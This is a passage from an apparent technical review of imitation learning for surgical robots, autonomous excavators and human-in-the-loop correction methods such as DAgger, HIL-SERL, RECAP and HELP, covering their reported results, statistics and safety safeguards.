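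Nelson and colleagues trained Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 further on 601 hours of surgical data from the collection. They then fine-tuned the result, GR00T-H, on SutureBot and compared it with ACT, the original GR00T and a world-action model called LingBot-VA. GR00T-H finished the whole suture in 5 of 20 trials, and the other three models finished none. Most of the difference arose when the robot had to push the needle through. GR00T-H got past that step in 12 trials, compared with 4 each for ACT and the original GR00T and 1 for LingBot-VA.

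By itself, five successes against none is only borderline evidence, with a p-value of about 0.047 for any one pair of models. But GR00T-H also beat the original GR00T on individual steps with three different surgical robots, and that overall difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. When each step was scored separately after training on all six hours, GR00T-H averaged about 73 percent, ACT 50 percent and the original GR00T 37 percent. The general-purpose model again did worse than ACT, but the version with surgical data did better.

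The comparison somewhat disadvantaged ACT. Over the months of testing, the instruments wore down and the team had to replace cameras with slightly different ones, and ACT scored below its original results. GR00T-H was less affected by these changes, which is useful in itself because hospital instruments wear down too.

On pork belly, the researchers split a suture into 29 steps and tested each one ten times. GR00T-H's average success rate was 64 percent. It tied knots without a failure, but the two steps that cut the thread succeeded only two and three times out of ten. If a robot had to do the steps in order without retries, failures at those two steps alone would stop about 94 percent of sutures. Nelson and colleagues add that the policy cannot detect torn tissue, a broken instrument or a patient who moves.

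### Learning from operations that no robot recorded

Surgeons have published far more video than robot data. In *SurgVIL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated robot commands from this video. Their software adjusts a computer model of the instrument until its outline matches each frame, then converts the changes in position between frames into commands. The estimated positions are off by 6 to 10 millimetres on average, so the researchers combined them with accurate recordings of teleoperation on artificial tissue.

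One task was to cut a clipped duct or artery. The researchers trained three policies on 700 recordings from an artificial gallbladder, with and without 700 video clips, and gave each version 20 attempts per condition. The conditions included abnormal tissue, in which the duct and artery were in swapped positions or only partly dissected.

| Policy | Training data | Artificial gallbladder | Normal real tissue | Abnormal real tissue |
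| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACT | Robot recordings only | 16/20 | 3/20 | 3/20 |
| ACT | With video | 17/20 | 14/20 | 10/20 |
| π0 | Robot recordings only | 10/20 | 0/20 | 2/20 |
| π0 | With video | 13/20 | 7/20 | 4/20 |
| GR00T-H | Robot recordings only | 16/20 | 4/20 | 5/20 |
| GR00T-H | With video | 14/20 | 11/20 | 10/20 |

The gains on real tissue are large. In a second task, picking up a needle, the researchers tested what produced the gains. Doubling the number of recordings on an artificial pad made the policies slightly worse on tissue, much as extra demonstrations in the same room did little for Lin and colleagues' household robots. Video raised success on tissue by 16.7 percentage points when the policy had the estimated movements, but by only 2.5 points when they were set to zero, so the estimates helped even though they were rough.

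The cutting result is limited evidence about ordinary surgical video, however, because the 700 clips came from ImitateCholec and showed pig gallbladders that the same university had recorded with the same type of robot. The needle clips are a better test because they came from other da Vinci recordings. In the needle task, the best policy picked up the needle in 14 of 20 attempts on pig liver and gallbladder, and in 9 of 20 on chicken breast with fake blood. Even with video, the best policies failed on half of the abnormal gallbladders, and policies trained without video often went for the wrong tube.

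Yee and colleagues (September 2026) clipped small sensors to the shafts and handles of hand-held instruments, because most keyhole surgery still uses them. The sensors measure how the instrument is tilted and turned, how deep it is in the body and how far its jaws are open. A surgeon removed the appendix from each of four live rabbits, rehearsing the cut several times in each animal before making it. This produced 849 usable demonstrations in 135 minutes of recording. A robot helped calibrate the sensors' timing but recorded no demonstrations.

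The robot's success depended heavily on sensor timing. In an earlier version of the device, the depth reading lagged about a third of a second behind the tilt reading. With each sensor's delay corrected separately, the robot lifted the appendix in 81 percent of simulated trials, up from 19 percent. Yet the policy trained on uncorrected data had the lower prediction error, another example of the problem Park and Levine found with judging policies by their loss.

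The researchers trained a diffusion policy on the live recordings and ran it on four other rabbits, using two general-purpose robot arms. In three of the four, the policy grasped and lifted the appendix, then cut it with an electrically heated instrument. Each run took 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth rabbit, a safety limit on the joints stopped an arm at the moment of handover, before the policy had done anything, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

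This is the strongest result so far for learning from surgeons' own movements, because the surgeon worked on living tissue with ordinary instruments. During the operation, though, the surgeon had to press a key to move the policy to each new phase, because the network meant to recognise the current phase agreed with the surgeon only 24.6 percent of the time. The result is also less certain than SRT-H's because it rests on three completed runs rather than eight. By the same calculation, the policy's true failure rate could be as high as 63 percent.

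Yee and colleagues also fine-tuned GR00T-H on their recordings from dead rabbits. In simulation, it never closed the robot's jaws on the tissue. The researchers were testing a rival to their own design, and they gave GR00T-H no information about the phase of the operation. Still, the result suggests that 601 hours of surgical data aren't yet enough to make a model that adapts easily to any surgical robot.

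### Humanoids at the operating table

In July 2026, *Nature* published a report of two gallbladder removals on live pigs using humanoid robots. Surgeons teleoperated the robots, as Cockerill (2026) makes clear in *World First*, although headlines credited the robots with the surgery. Engineers and surgeons at the University of California San Diego built adapters so that the robot, called Surgie, could hold ordinary surgical tools. The university presents the system as a way to bring remote surgery to places that can't afford a specialised operating room. The operations could also supply demonstrations for training, but they don't show that a humanoid can operate without a surgeon controlling it.

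### How a surgeon could supervise one step

Krieger told Science Friday that the goal is "always surgeon supervision", with the surgeon watching the robot do parts of an operation and stepping in if necessary. Krieger expects it to be a while before robots do whole procedures such as gallbladder removal, but thinks they could handle suction and hold tissue within a few years, much as cars gained parking assistance. The FDA has already approved a system that moves the camera by itself. Mistakes in these jobs are usually easy to reverse, unlike a cut.

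A natural point for the surgeon to hand clipping and cutting over to the robot is after exposing the duct and the artery and confirming which is which. If the anatomy is unusual, the surgeon can carry on by hand. This would keep the robot close to its training conditions and leave a person to make the decision on which policies made their most dangerous errors in the *SurgVIL* tests.

The surgeon then watches the endoscope image and can correct the robot by voice. According to The Robot Report, SRT-H accepts spoken corrections such as "move the left arm a bit to the left", which take the same form as the corrections it generates itself. Voice works for adjusting a clip applier that is slightly out of place, but it is too slow to stop scissors that are already closing, and even taking over by hand may be too late. Krieger's team ran the robot slowly so that people had time to step in, which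 probably accounts for some of the 41 percent difference in speed.

Software can block irreversible actions until certain conditions are met. In the rabbit operations, the heated instrument came on only if the policy's signal was strong enough, the policy sent the request twice in a row, the jaws were closed, someone had armed the system and an operator's safety switch allowed it. The two requests could be a fifth of a second apart, so requiring both screens out a stray signal but doesn't give a person time to think. Asking the surgeon to approve each cut would give them that time. SRT-H already stops for someone to swap the clip applier for scissors, so a confirmation at that point would add only a few seconds.

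The handover needs checks as well. Before each run, the surgeon in the rabbit study compared six readings of the instruments' starting positions with the range in the demonstrations. In two of the three successful operations, the surgeon went ahead with only four of the six readings within range. Surgeons who get used to doing this may also go ahead when an out-of-range reading is a sign of a real problem.

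Finally, the surgeon's controls can fail. During a pig gallbladder operation with the experimental console in *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms*, feedback from the robot stalled for 3.7 minutes and the team had to restart the software. An arm that freezes while pulling on the gallbladder may keep pulling, so someone beside the patient has to be able to release the instruments and finish the operation by hand.

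## Can operators' recordings teach an excavator to dig?

Excavator operators, like surgeons, steer a machine all day as part of paid work, but recording them doesn't raise concerns about patient privacy. Mistakes are also easier to correct in digging than in surgery, since a policy that brings up half a bucket of soil can go back for the rest. The main danger is to people nearby, because the arm of a 30-ton excavator reaches about 11 metres and can kill someone with one bad swing.

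### What a day's digging records

An excavator digs with four joints, which swing the cab, lift the boom, extend the stick and curl the bucket. An ALOHA arm has more joints but is easier to control, because electric motors follow commands more closely than hydraulics do. Moving an excavator's joystick opens a valve that lets oil into a cylinder, and the joint responds after a delay. Each valve also has a dead zone, a range of small joystick movements that have no effect. A cylinder's speed can also depend on its direction. On the scaled-down excavator in *From Target Selection to Digging* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the boom's cylinder moves at up to 35 millimetres a second one way and 18.5 the other.

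Each scoop also reshapes the pile, so a path that filled the bucket last time may now miss the soil or hit a rock. *Learning to Capture Rocks using an Excavator* (2025) points out that copying an operator's path without allowing for the soil's resistance can stall the machine.

Ordinary work can supply joystick commands and video. Bedrock Robotics, a company that automates excavators, builds training datasets from footage shot in operators' cabs. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, worked on the project and says software labels each clip by the attachment in use, such as a lifting hook or a trenching bucket. Video doesn't directly measure joint angles or the shape of the ground, so those need extra sensors. *ExACT* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used a 21.5-ton excavator with tilt sensors on the boom, stick and bucket, a rotation sensor for the cab, a laser scanner, cameras and satellite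 positioning. Its valves were controlled electronically, so either a computer or a person with a remote control could drive it.

### Early results from a few recordings

ExACT applied ACT, the action-chunking method from the ALOHA station, to an excavator. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu recorded 8 to 12 demonstrations for each of three tasks, with each demonstration lasting 18 to 40 seconds, and held one back for testing. The policy learned to bring the bucket to a traffic cone. When it had to dig and dump by setting the valves, it missed the quick changes in the operator's commands. For the longest task, the researchers had the policy set joint positions instead, and it then followed the recorded movement closely.

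All of this testing took place in a simple simulator. The policy received camera images and laser maps from the held-out recording, whatever the simulated arm did. A mistake therefore changed the joint readings but not the camera images or laser maps, so the tests hid much of the compounding error that a real machine would show. The simulator also treated joint speed as proportional to valve opening, leaving out the delay and the dead zone.

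### When programs give the demonstrations

Human demonstrations on full-size excavators are expensive, so Zhai, Terenzi and colleagues at ETH Zurich used software to generate nearly all the demonstrations for *ExT* (2025). They first trained a digging program in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions and learns from a score. It succeeded in about 98 percent of digs across a wide range of simulated soils. They recorded 150,000 of its successful digs, equal to about 15 days of continuous digging. A conventional script supplied 150,000 demonstrations of dumping and 150,000 of moving the empty bucket. Generating these took less than two hours on one graphics card.

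People supplied 2,000 of the demonstrations, less than half a percent of the total. The researchers hid obstacles in the simulated ground, let the digging program run into them, and had a person take over to free the bucket. This took about three hours, and doing it on a real machine would have risked damaging the machine.

Zhai and colleagues then trained one network on all four tasks by behaviour cloning. In simulation it dug successfully 98.8 percent of the time, about as well as the program it had copied. The benefit of copying was that it made a new task easier to learn. A network pretrained on digging and moving, then trained on 1,000 demonstrations of dumping, dumped successfully 96 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for a network trained only on those 1,000 demonstrations.

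The four-task policy also worked on a real excavator, a Menzi Muck M545, without further training. It completed six cycles of digging, dumping and returning, at 36 seconds and 0.96 cubic metres of soil per cycle. It dug within about 11 centimetres of the intended spot on average, and in another trial it backed out after hitting a buried rock. A simple hand-written program chose which task came next. Six cycles are too few to establish reliability, because by the calculation used for the eight gallbladders, they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39 percent per cycle.

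### IL-ACT and the stopping-distance limit

*IL-ACT* (Heydari Shahna, Kim and colleagues, 2026) develops a controller for a 30-ton excavator, starting from logs of real operators on 15 dates. ACT here stands for adaptive Cartesian tracking, not action chunking. Ten times a second, a small network reads the joint angles and the distance to the target, and proposes a speed for each joint. A tracking controller measures how far the bucket's tip is from where it should be and corrects the speeds. It also adjusts for joints that respond more weakly than expected.

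A final step, the governor, caps each joint's speed so that the joint can stop before it reaches the end of its permitted range. The distance needed to stop from speed v is

D(v) = T Σₙ max(v − naT, 0)

where T is the time between commands (0.1 seconds), a is the greatest permitted deceleration, and n counts the steps from zero. The boom's top speed is 0.4 degrees a second and its deceleration limit is 0.5 degrees per second squared, so it needs 0.18 degrees to stop. The governor allows only speeds for which D(v) is no more than the distance left.

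The governor protects the machine's joints rather than people. It has no information about people nearby, and it calculates from the commanded position, which a real hydraulic arm would lag behind. The speed limits are also very low. At 0.6 degrees a second, a quarter turn of the cab would take two and a half minutes, while ExT's real excavator finished its whole cycle in 36 seconds.

Heydari Shahna and colleagues tested IL-ACT only in simulation, on moving the bucket to a point or along a path. With simulated valve lag, dead zones and friction, the tracking controller cut the typical error along a spiral path from 2.5 millimetres to 0.06. But at 100 fixed targets under the same conditions, the network alone ended closer on average, 1.1 millimetres from the target compared with 4.7 with the controller.

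The operators' logs made no consistent difference. Networks trained first on the logs did better than networks that started from random weights in 16 of 30 comparisons, about what chance would give. Both kinds then trained on the same joint speeds, which a program calculated from the arm's geometry. Such a program already calculates good speeds for moves like these, so there may be little left to learn from an operator.

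### Telling the policy where to dig

Clearing a pile also requires choosing where to take each scoop. In *Vision Guided Target Conditioned Control for Autonomous Excavation*, Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2026) marked the area to dig on the policy's camera image. For the training data, operators recorded what the researchers call paired demonstrations, digging the same simulated pile, or a very similar one, several times with different areas marked. If every pile came with only one marked area, the policy could learn to choose where to dig from the pile's appearance and ignore the mark.

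| Who or what dug, in simulation | Soil delivered in one scoop | Share of pile removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human operators | 485 kg | 84.4% |
| Policy with marked area, paired demonstrations | 405 kg | 76.8% |
| Policy with marked area, unpaired demonstrations | Not reported | 27.4% |
| Policy without marked area | 418 kg | 15.7% |

The policy without a marked area did slightly better on a single scoop, but it could not be directed to a new part of the pile, a problem that a one-scoop test would have missed. The simulation included only loose sand, so it doesn't show how the policy would handle clay or buried rocks.

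### Demonstrations where the bucket meets the soil

*From Target Selection to Digging*, a September 2026 paper from the same group, uses human demonstrations only for digging. Its system runs on a real, scaled-down hydraulic excavator. Software picks a target from a laser map of the pile, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation moves the bucket there. An ACT policy trained on the demonstrations then digs and lifts. The reinforcement-learning policy carries the load to the truck, where a fixed routine empties the bucket.

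The digging policy learned from 104 scoops by professional operators. In 20 test scoops, it delivered an average of 6.52 kilograms, compared with 6.95 for the professionals, 5.15 for the system's developer operating the machine by hand, and 2.68 for a routine that moved the joints through fixed positions. In three longer runs, the system took five scoops in a row without help, at 39 to 47 seconds each, compared with 32 seconds for the professionals.

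This is the clearest evidence here that an excavator can learn to dig from operators' recordings on a real machine. The fixed routine was a weak baseline, though, because it didn't adjust its movements to the soil. Zhao, Pan and colleagues also left three interrupted starts out of the comparison, two of them because the digging policy wasn't ready. All the tests used one soil and a machine that stayed in place.

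Reinforcement learning can handle contact with the soil as well. In *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation*, Kadokawa, Alcantara Tacora and colleagues (2026) trained a policy without demonstrations to remove buried objects. Before each scoop, the policy uses an observation of the ground to set four numbers: two for position, one for depth and one for drag distance. A conventional program turns these into a movement. Training began with objects on the surface and gradually moved to deeper ones, which also reduced computing time because shallow scenes need fewer simulated soil particles. The policy passed 90 percent success in simulation within three days, while a standard method reached about 20 percent after a week. It then removed steel objects with a real 12-ton excavator, though less efficiently than expert operators.

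Demonstrations therefore seem unnecessary for moving the bucket through the air, where scripts and reinforcement learning already work. They are more useful for the few seconds when the bucket is in the ground, and for awkward events such as freeing it from a pipe, where scripts and scoring rules are hard to write. Whether demonstrations work better than reinforcement learning for ordinary digging is still unknown, because none of these studies compared the two on the same machine and soil.

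### Excavators with empty cabs

Bedrock Robotics, co-founded by former engineers of the self-driving car company Waymo, uses autonomous excavators on jobsites rather than just in test pits. Obando reported in *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites* (2026) that its machines were digging with nobody in the cab, after a year of testing on active sites under human supervision. Oitzman (2026), in *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off*, lists three projects in Nevada and Texas, including a water treatment plant. The machines clear earth, cut and fill ground, and make rough cuts before more detailed work. In August they were all new excavators that Bedrock had fitted out and tested at its headquarters, but the company plans to convert customers' own machines.

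A site manager sets the plan, and the excavator carries it out. Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026) reports that paid work began in mid-August and that no physical barrier separates the excavator from other equipment. If a person or an unauthorised object comes too close, the machine stops automatically until the area is clear. If it gets stuck, it "calls home", in the words of Bedrock's technology chief, Kevin Peterson. "Fully autonomous" here means that nobody sits in the cab, though people elsewhere still handle some problems.

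Bedrock Robotics trains its excavators partly on operators' recordings, but what share of the training they make up is not public. A Bedrock job advert for a *Machine Learning Engineer* lists both behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning. In ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Moves Earth With Autonomous Excavators*, Dan Green of the contractor Sundt says the system learns from several very experienced operators because each digs differently. Bedrock claims "tens of thousands of hours in the field". If most of those hours are usable demonstrations, which the company hasn't shown, this would be one of the largest robot datasets anywhere.

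The published accounts also give no figures for how often the machines call for help, how many machines one person looks after, or how often they stop too late or for no reason. Nor do they specify whether the person who answers a call steers the machine or only gives it a new instruction. Bedrock's system had moved about 50,000 cubic metres of soil on one of Sundt's sites, where Green said Bedrock's machines accounted for about 10 percent of excavator use, but the volume moved doesn't show how much human help the machines needed or how reliably they stopped.

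According to ENR, the construction company Bechtel has used excavators from Built Robotics to dig trenches for solar farms in Texas. MHW Magazine's *Real-X excavator marks major step towards autonomous construction* (2026) reports that an autonomous excavator from Develon, a South Korean brand, has worked on a live site for the first time. The Japanese maker Kobelco sells K-DIVE, a system that lets a person operate an excavator from an office. Remote systems like this could be a good source of demonstrations because every command already passes through a computer and the operator sees only what the sensors capture.

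### From one machine to another, and to hands

A recording of joystick movements is specific to the excavator it was made on, because other excavators have different valves, delays and dead zones. A recording of the bucket's path should transfer more easily, because each machine's controller can compute its own commands to follow it. Size and strength still matter, because a path that suits an 80-ton excavator may stall a 20-ton one.

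The Robot Report describes Bedrock's system on machines of 20 to 80 tons from several manufacturers. This shows one company can adapt its system to many excavators, but not how much new data each one needed. ExT offers a more controlled test, though only in simulation. When Zhai and colleagues replaced the 1.4-metre-wide bucket with a narrower one, the policy succeeded less often until they trained it further by reinforcement learning. None of the research described here tested a policy on a different full-size excavator from the one it was trained on.

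The recordings are probably of little use for robot hands, because they contain no fingers or grasps and almost everything the bucket touches is soil or rock. The methods are more useful. ACT went from ALOHA's arms to excavators, and paired demonstrations went from excavators to a simulated gripper arm. Zhao, Pan and colleagues trained the arm on its own demonstrations to pick one marked block out of four. It succeeded 63 percent of the time with 200 unpaired demonstrations and 96 percent with 200 paired ones.

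## Can human corrections carry a policy beyond its demonstrations?

A skilled excavator operator rarely wedges the bucket under a pipe, so recordings of ordinary work rarely show how to free it. A person can fill gaps like this by watching the policy run and supplying the right action when it goes wrong.

### DAgger and its linear bound

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to collect such corrections in rounds:

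1. An expert gives demonstrations, and a first policy learns from them by behaviour cloning.
2. The policy runs, and a computer records the states it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action they would have taken.
4. The team adds the labelled states to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on everything.

The team repeats steps 2 to 4 and keeps the policy that does best on held-out data. If the first policy tends to pick up a battery at a slant, the second round will include many examples of slanted batteries, each paired with the command that would straighten it.

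To see why this helps, imagine that the policy controls the first t steps of a task and the expert controls the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes the expected cost only if the policy and the expert would choose different actions at that step, and then by at most u. The chance of a different choice is ε on average, so moving the handover through all T steps gives

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

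Suppose the expert can correct any mistake at the cost of one step, so u = 1. With T = 500 and ε = 0.001, the bound on extra cost is 0.5, compared with 250 under the quadratic bound for plain cloning. DAgger's full guarantee also includes a constant that doesn't grow with T.

The comparison slightly favors DAgger because it uses the same ε in both bounds. In the linear bound, ε covers the policy's own states, which are more varied than the expert's, so a network may make more errors in them. The value of u matters even more. If the robot drops an egg on the first step, no expert can recover and every later step is lost, so u can be as large as 500 and the bound is 250 again. The proof also uses a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, which would be hundreds here, while robotics teams often stop after two or three.

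### Letting the person decide when to take over

Labelling is awkward for people. In the simplest form of DAgger, the expert turns a steering wheel while the policy drives, and the car doesn't respond to the expert. In another form, control switches at random between the expert and the policy, which feels like a lag in the steering. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue that both forms make the labels worse, and that letting a half-trained policy drive is dangerous.

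In the human-gated version, the policy drives until the person judges that it has entered an unsafe state. The person then takes full control, steers back to safety and returns control to the policy. The computer adds only the person's actions during these takeovers to the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a car that had to weave between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. They used a real car with simulated obstacles and a safety driver on board. The expert took over by turning the wheel and gave control back by pressing a button. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster than DAgger or plain cloning, measured by how often the car crashed or left the road. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the policy was in control more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the sense of lag had made the expert's labels worse.

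The linear bound doesn't automatically apply to HG-DAgger, because the bound relies on a correct action for every kind of state the policy visits. HG-DAgger has no labels for states where the policy was drifting but nobody had stepped in yet. It also depends on a person watching and reacting quickly, and Kelly and colleagues say it is unsuitable where people can't do this. In *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), the robot instead asks for help when a situation looks new or risky.

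### Adding reinforcement learning

A policy that clones corrections also copies the clumsy or slow ones. With reinforcement learning, a policy can use a correction to find a solution and then improve on it by practising.

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) call their version HIL-SERL. They first train a classifier to tell from camera images whether the task is done, which takes about five minutes of recording. An operator then gives 20 to 30 demonstrations. Next, the robot practises and earns a reward only when the classifier detects success. A person watches the practice and takes over with a 3D mouse when necessary.

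The program keeps demonstrations in one store and practice in another. It saves the person's corrections in both, but the robot's own actions only in the practice store. Each training batch takes half its examples from each store, so human actions count for much more than their share of the recorded time. A second network estimates how much reward each action will eventually lead to, and the policy shifts towards actions with higher estimates. Rewards that come sooner count for more, so the policy also learns to work faster.

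HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 trials on each of 12 tasks and subtasks, including inserting a memory module and fitting a timing belt. Most took 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Imitation policies averaged 49.7 percent success. On the ten tasks where they were trained with HG-DAgger, using the same number of practice runs as HIL-SERL and a similar number of corrections, they averaged about 54 percent. HIL-SERL took 5.4 seconds per task on average, compared with 9.6 for imitation.

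Corrections made a large difference on some tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the same reinforcement learning method inserted the memory module in 48 percent of trials and never fitted a car dashboard panel. It flipped an object in a pan in 100 percent of trials without corrections. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, it failed every trial on all three tasks.

A run of 100 successes is still compatible with a failure rate of 3 percent, by the calculation used for the eight gallbladders. Each policy also learned only one task at one workstation. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises methods of this kind for learning a whole task without separating its stages, and for not explicitly dealing with changes in what the cameras see. Newer methods are largely similar. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for example, also starts with 20 demonstrations and takes corrections through a 3D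 mouse, but makes the value estimates depend more on actions close to the person's.

### What π*0.6 learned from people and from practice

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, combined corrections and practice in a large vision-language-action model. Their method, RECAP, starts with a value function, a network that looks at the camera images and predicts how many steps remain until the task is done. Failed attempts get a large penalty. Comparing two predictions gives the advantage of the actions in between:

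A = R(now) − R(N steps later) − N

R is the predicted number of remaining steps. Suppose the network predicts 1,000 steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 900. The robot is 50 steps ahead of schedule, so A = 50. If the robot instead grips something badly during those 50 steps and the prediction rises to 1,200, it is 250 steps behind schedule, so A = −250.

A value function helps find mistakes that only cause trouble later. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025) gives the example of a robot that picks up the coffee holder of an espresso machine at the wrong angle and then can't insert it. A good value function predicts that the task will take longer as soon as the robot grips the holder badly, before the insertion fails.

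RECAP marks each action as positive if its advantage is above a threshold and negative otherwise. The policy trains on all the data, with the mark as an extra input. When the robot runs, the policy always receives the positive mark. Amin and colleagues mark every human correction as positive, whatever the value function predicts.

A model trained on corrections and practice had more than twice as many successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry as the same model trained only on demonstrations of the task. Its failure rate was roughly half as high. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

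Some of the improvement needed no corrections. For T-shirts and shorts, for example, the robots made 300 uncorrected attempts in each of two rounds. Success rose above 90 percent, and throughput rose by half. In another test, the policy often folded a shirt with the collar facing down. Two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, fixed this, and success reached 97 percent. Box assembly used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections per round. Its throughput fell after the first round but was twice the starting level after the second. Because the box policy trained on both kinds of data together, this result doesn't show how much the corrections contributed.

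Amin and colleagues see corrections as a way to fix large mistakes and show the policy solutions it wouldn't find by itself. They say that taking over disrupts the task, that even expert operators correct unevenly, and that corrections do little to make the policy faster. In their experience, corrections alone are therefore worse training data than the theory behind DAgger assumes. The robot's own practice also took human labour, since people still judged the outcomes and reset the scenes.

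### HELP: two people and twelve robots

Once robots can practise by themselves, resets and corrections take up most of a person's time. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2026) describes a system designed to get more from that time. Two people supervise twelve robots, and each person has a different job.

The floor operator walks among the robots with a portable keyboard, watches for problems and resets the scenes. The teleoperator stays in one place with a virtual-reality headset and only makes corrections, since walking around and resetting scenes would waste their skill. Zhai and colleagues say it can take weeks or months to train a good teleoperator, who has to learn habits such as slowing down before inserting a test tube.

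A takeover begins when the floor operator presses a key or a prediction model raises an alarm. The robot discards its queued movements and waits. The system sends that robot's camera feed to the teleoperator's headset, and the teleoperator gets control once the headset's commands start to arrive. The policy fills in missing commands if the connection drops briefly, but the robot holds its position if the gap is longer. After an attempt, the robot locks itself so the floor operator can safely reach in and reset the scene.

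Each key press also trains the alarm. The camera images from that moment become an example of needing help, and images from normal operation become examples of not needing it. The floor operator learns which scenes the policy often fails in and sets them up so that the teleoperator can record more recoveries.

The robots' own attempts mix good and bad behaviour. A robot might reach for a tube, drop it, hover, pick it up again and insert it. A policy that copied the whole recording would also learn to drop the tube. A separate vision-language model, VLAC-CUT, therefore estimates how far the task has progressed at each moment and cuts the recording into four kinds of segment: progress, idling, actions that lead to failure, and recovery. The policy trains only on the progress and recovery segments.

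VLAC-CUT recognises progress better than setbacks. On recordings it was not trained on, its average precision was 95.9 percent for progress and 39.5 percent for setbacks. Setbacks are harder to rank well because they are rare, and the best competing model reached only 22 percent on them. Even so, VLAC-CUT probably misses some harmful segments.

Zhai and colleagues tested the system with π0.5 on four laboratory tasks. The table shows success rates and completed tasks per hour. In the last round, both versions started from the same policy and used the same number of corrections.

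| Task | Before corrections | Last round, corrections only | Last round, with the robots' own segments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Putting a beaker in a refrigerator | 20%, 10 an hour | 60%, 33 an hour | 80%, 42 an hour |
| Loading a microplate reader | 30%, 13 an hour | 60%, 25 an hour | 90%, 42 an hour |
| Moving four test tubes | 35%, 14 an hour | 70%, 28 an hour | 95%, 37 an hour |
| Placing a stir bar and beaker on a stirrer | 55%, 66 an hour | 70%, 83 an hour | 90%, 112 an hour |

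The success rates move in steps of five points, which suggests about 20 trials each, so any single comparison is uncertain. But the version with the robots' own segments did better in all seven comparisons across the two rounds. After the first round, the refrigerator, microplate and test-tube policies succeeded more often but took longer, because they had learned to make a mistake and then recover. After the second round, they worked faster again.

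The human time this saved is harder to estimate. Each person covered six robots on average, whereas ordinary teleoperation needs one person per robot. For the same number of corrections, adding the robots' own segments made the gain in success 2.21 times as large on average, and the gain in throughput 2.15 times as large. But Zhai and colleagues didn't report hours of work or try the same two people with fewer robots. The tasks-per-hour figures also match what robots would achieve with no pauses between attempts, so they seem to leave out reset time.

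People still had to do a lot of work, recording 457 ordinary demonstrations and then 1,627 corrections across the four tasks. The comparison also doesn't show how much the cutting helped, because Zhai and colleagues compared HELP with corrections alone, not with corrections plus uncut recordings.

### When rescue and data collection conflict

In HELP, a takeover both saves the beaker and provides a training example, but the best time to take over may differ for these two purposes.

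A correction that starts late may leave out the most useful data. If the operator takes over while the robot is struggling to insert the coffee holder, HG-DAgger records only how to rescue a bad insertion, so the policy learns nothing about the grasp that caused it. Keeping the whole recording helps if the training method can identify the bad actions, as RECAP does with its marks. Zhai and colleagues, who also train with flow matching, found no reliable way to use the failing segments as negative examples in their setting. They discard those segments, which keeps the policy from copying the bad grasp but doesn't teach it to avoid one.

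People collecting data may also have a reason to let errors continue. If an operator steps in at the first wobble, the robot is still in a familiar state and learns little from the recording. Luo and colleagues found that their policies improved faster when the person made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. They also advise against long takeovers that end in success, because these make the value estimates too optimistic. This advice is sensible when the worst outcome is a bent memory module, but following it near a patient or a child could cause an injury. None of these experiments measured whether operators delay stepping in, but a company that pays for recorded recoveries would give them a reason to.

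Judging a robot by how rarely people intervene creates a similar problem. Gao and colleagues point out that fewer interventions can lower costs, but that withholding help when the robot needs it can make the robot less safe. If an operator hesitates because they want to keep the count low, the rescue is worse and the count is misleading.

Corrections also become scarcer as the policy improves. In the last round of Kelly and colleagues' experiment, the expert supplied fewer labels because the policy needed less help. Physical Intelligence reports that pretraining the model with added data from its partner Weave, which makes laundry-folding robots, halved the interventions per load. As failures become rarer, learning about those that remain takes longer. If a policy fails in one task out of five, collecting 100 failures takes about 500 tasks. If it fails once in 1,000, collecting them takes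 about 100,000 tasks, or about 139 hours for twelve robots that each finish one task a minute. If only one in 1,000 of those failures would endanger somebody, the same robots would need almost 16 years to produce 100 dangerous cases. With fewer interventions, operators would also get less practice at taking over.

### Practising recoveries on purpose

In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found recovery behaviour in only 3.68 percent of the recordings in DROID, so they ask operators to record recoveries deliberately instead of waiting for failures to happen.

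In RaC, the operator takes over when the robot seems about to fail and first moves it back to a familiar position, even if this undoes some progress. The operator then completes the current step, and the recording ends. Stopping there avoids recording later steps that start from situations the operator and policy produced together. Hu and colleagues tested RaC on hanging up a shirt, sealing a container lid, packing a takeaway box and a simulated assembly task. It did better than the previous best method with a tenth of the data and collection time.

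RaC works partly because backing off is easier than completing the task. A collar has to go onto a hanger precisely, but the robot can hold the hanger almost anywhere above the shirt before trying again. If each try succeeds half the time and the tries are independent, the robot will succeed within three tries 87.5 percent of the time. Hu and colleagues found that success rose steadily with the number of recoveries the policy made.

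Backing off also reduces the conflict between rescue and data collection, since retreating from trouble is often the safest action and is also what the policy needs to learn. It doesn't help when the first mistake can't be undone, as with a cut duct or a spilled chemical. In such cases, teams can stage the approach to the mistake and stop before making it. SRT-H and ExT staged their failures on organs outside the body and in simulation, so no robot had to get into trouble near a patient or a bystander.

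People can only stage failures they can think of, though, and Zhai and colleagues built HELP because operators can't foresee every difficult case. The first example of an unexpected failure will often come from a robot at work. If the robot continuously logs its camera images and commands, the operator can step in at once without losing the record of what led up to the failure.

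## Can a robot tell when it needs a person?

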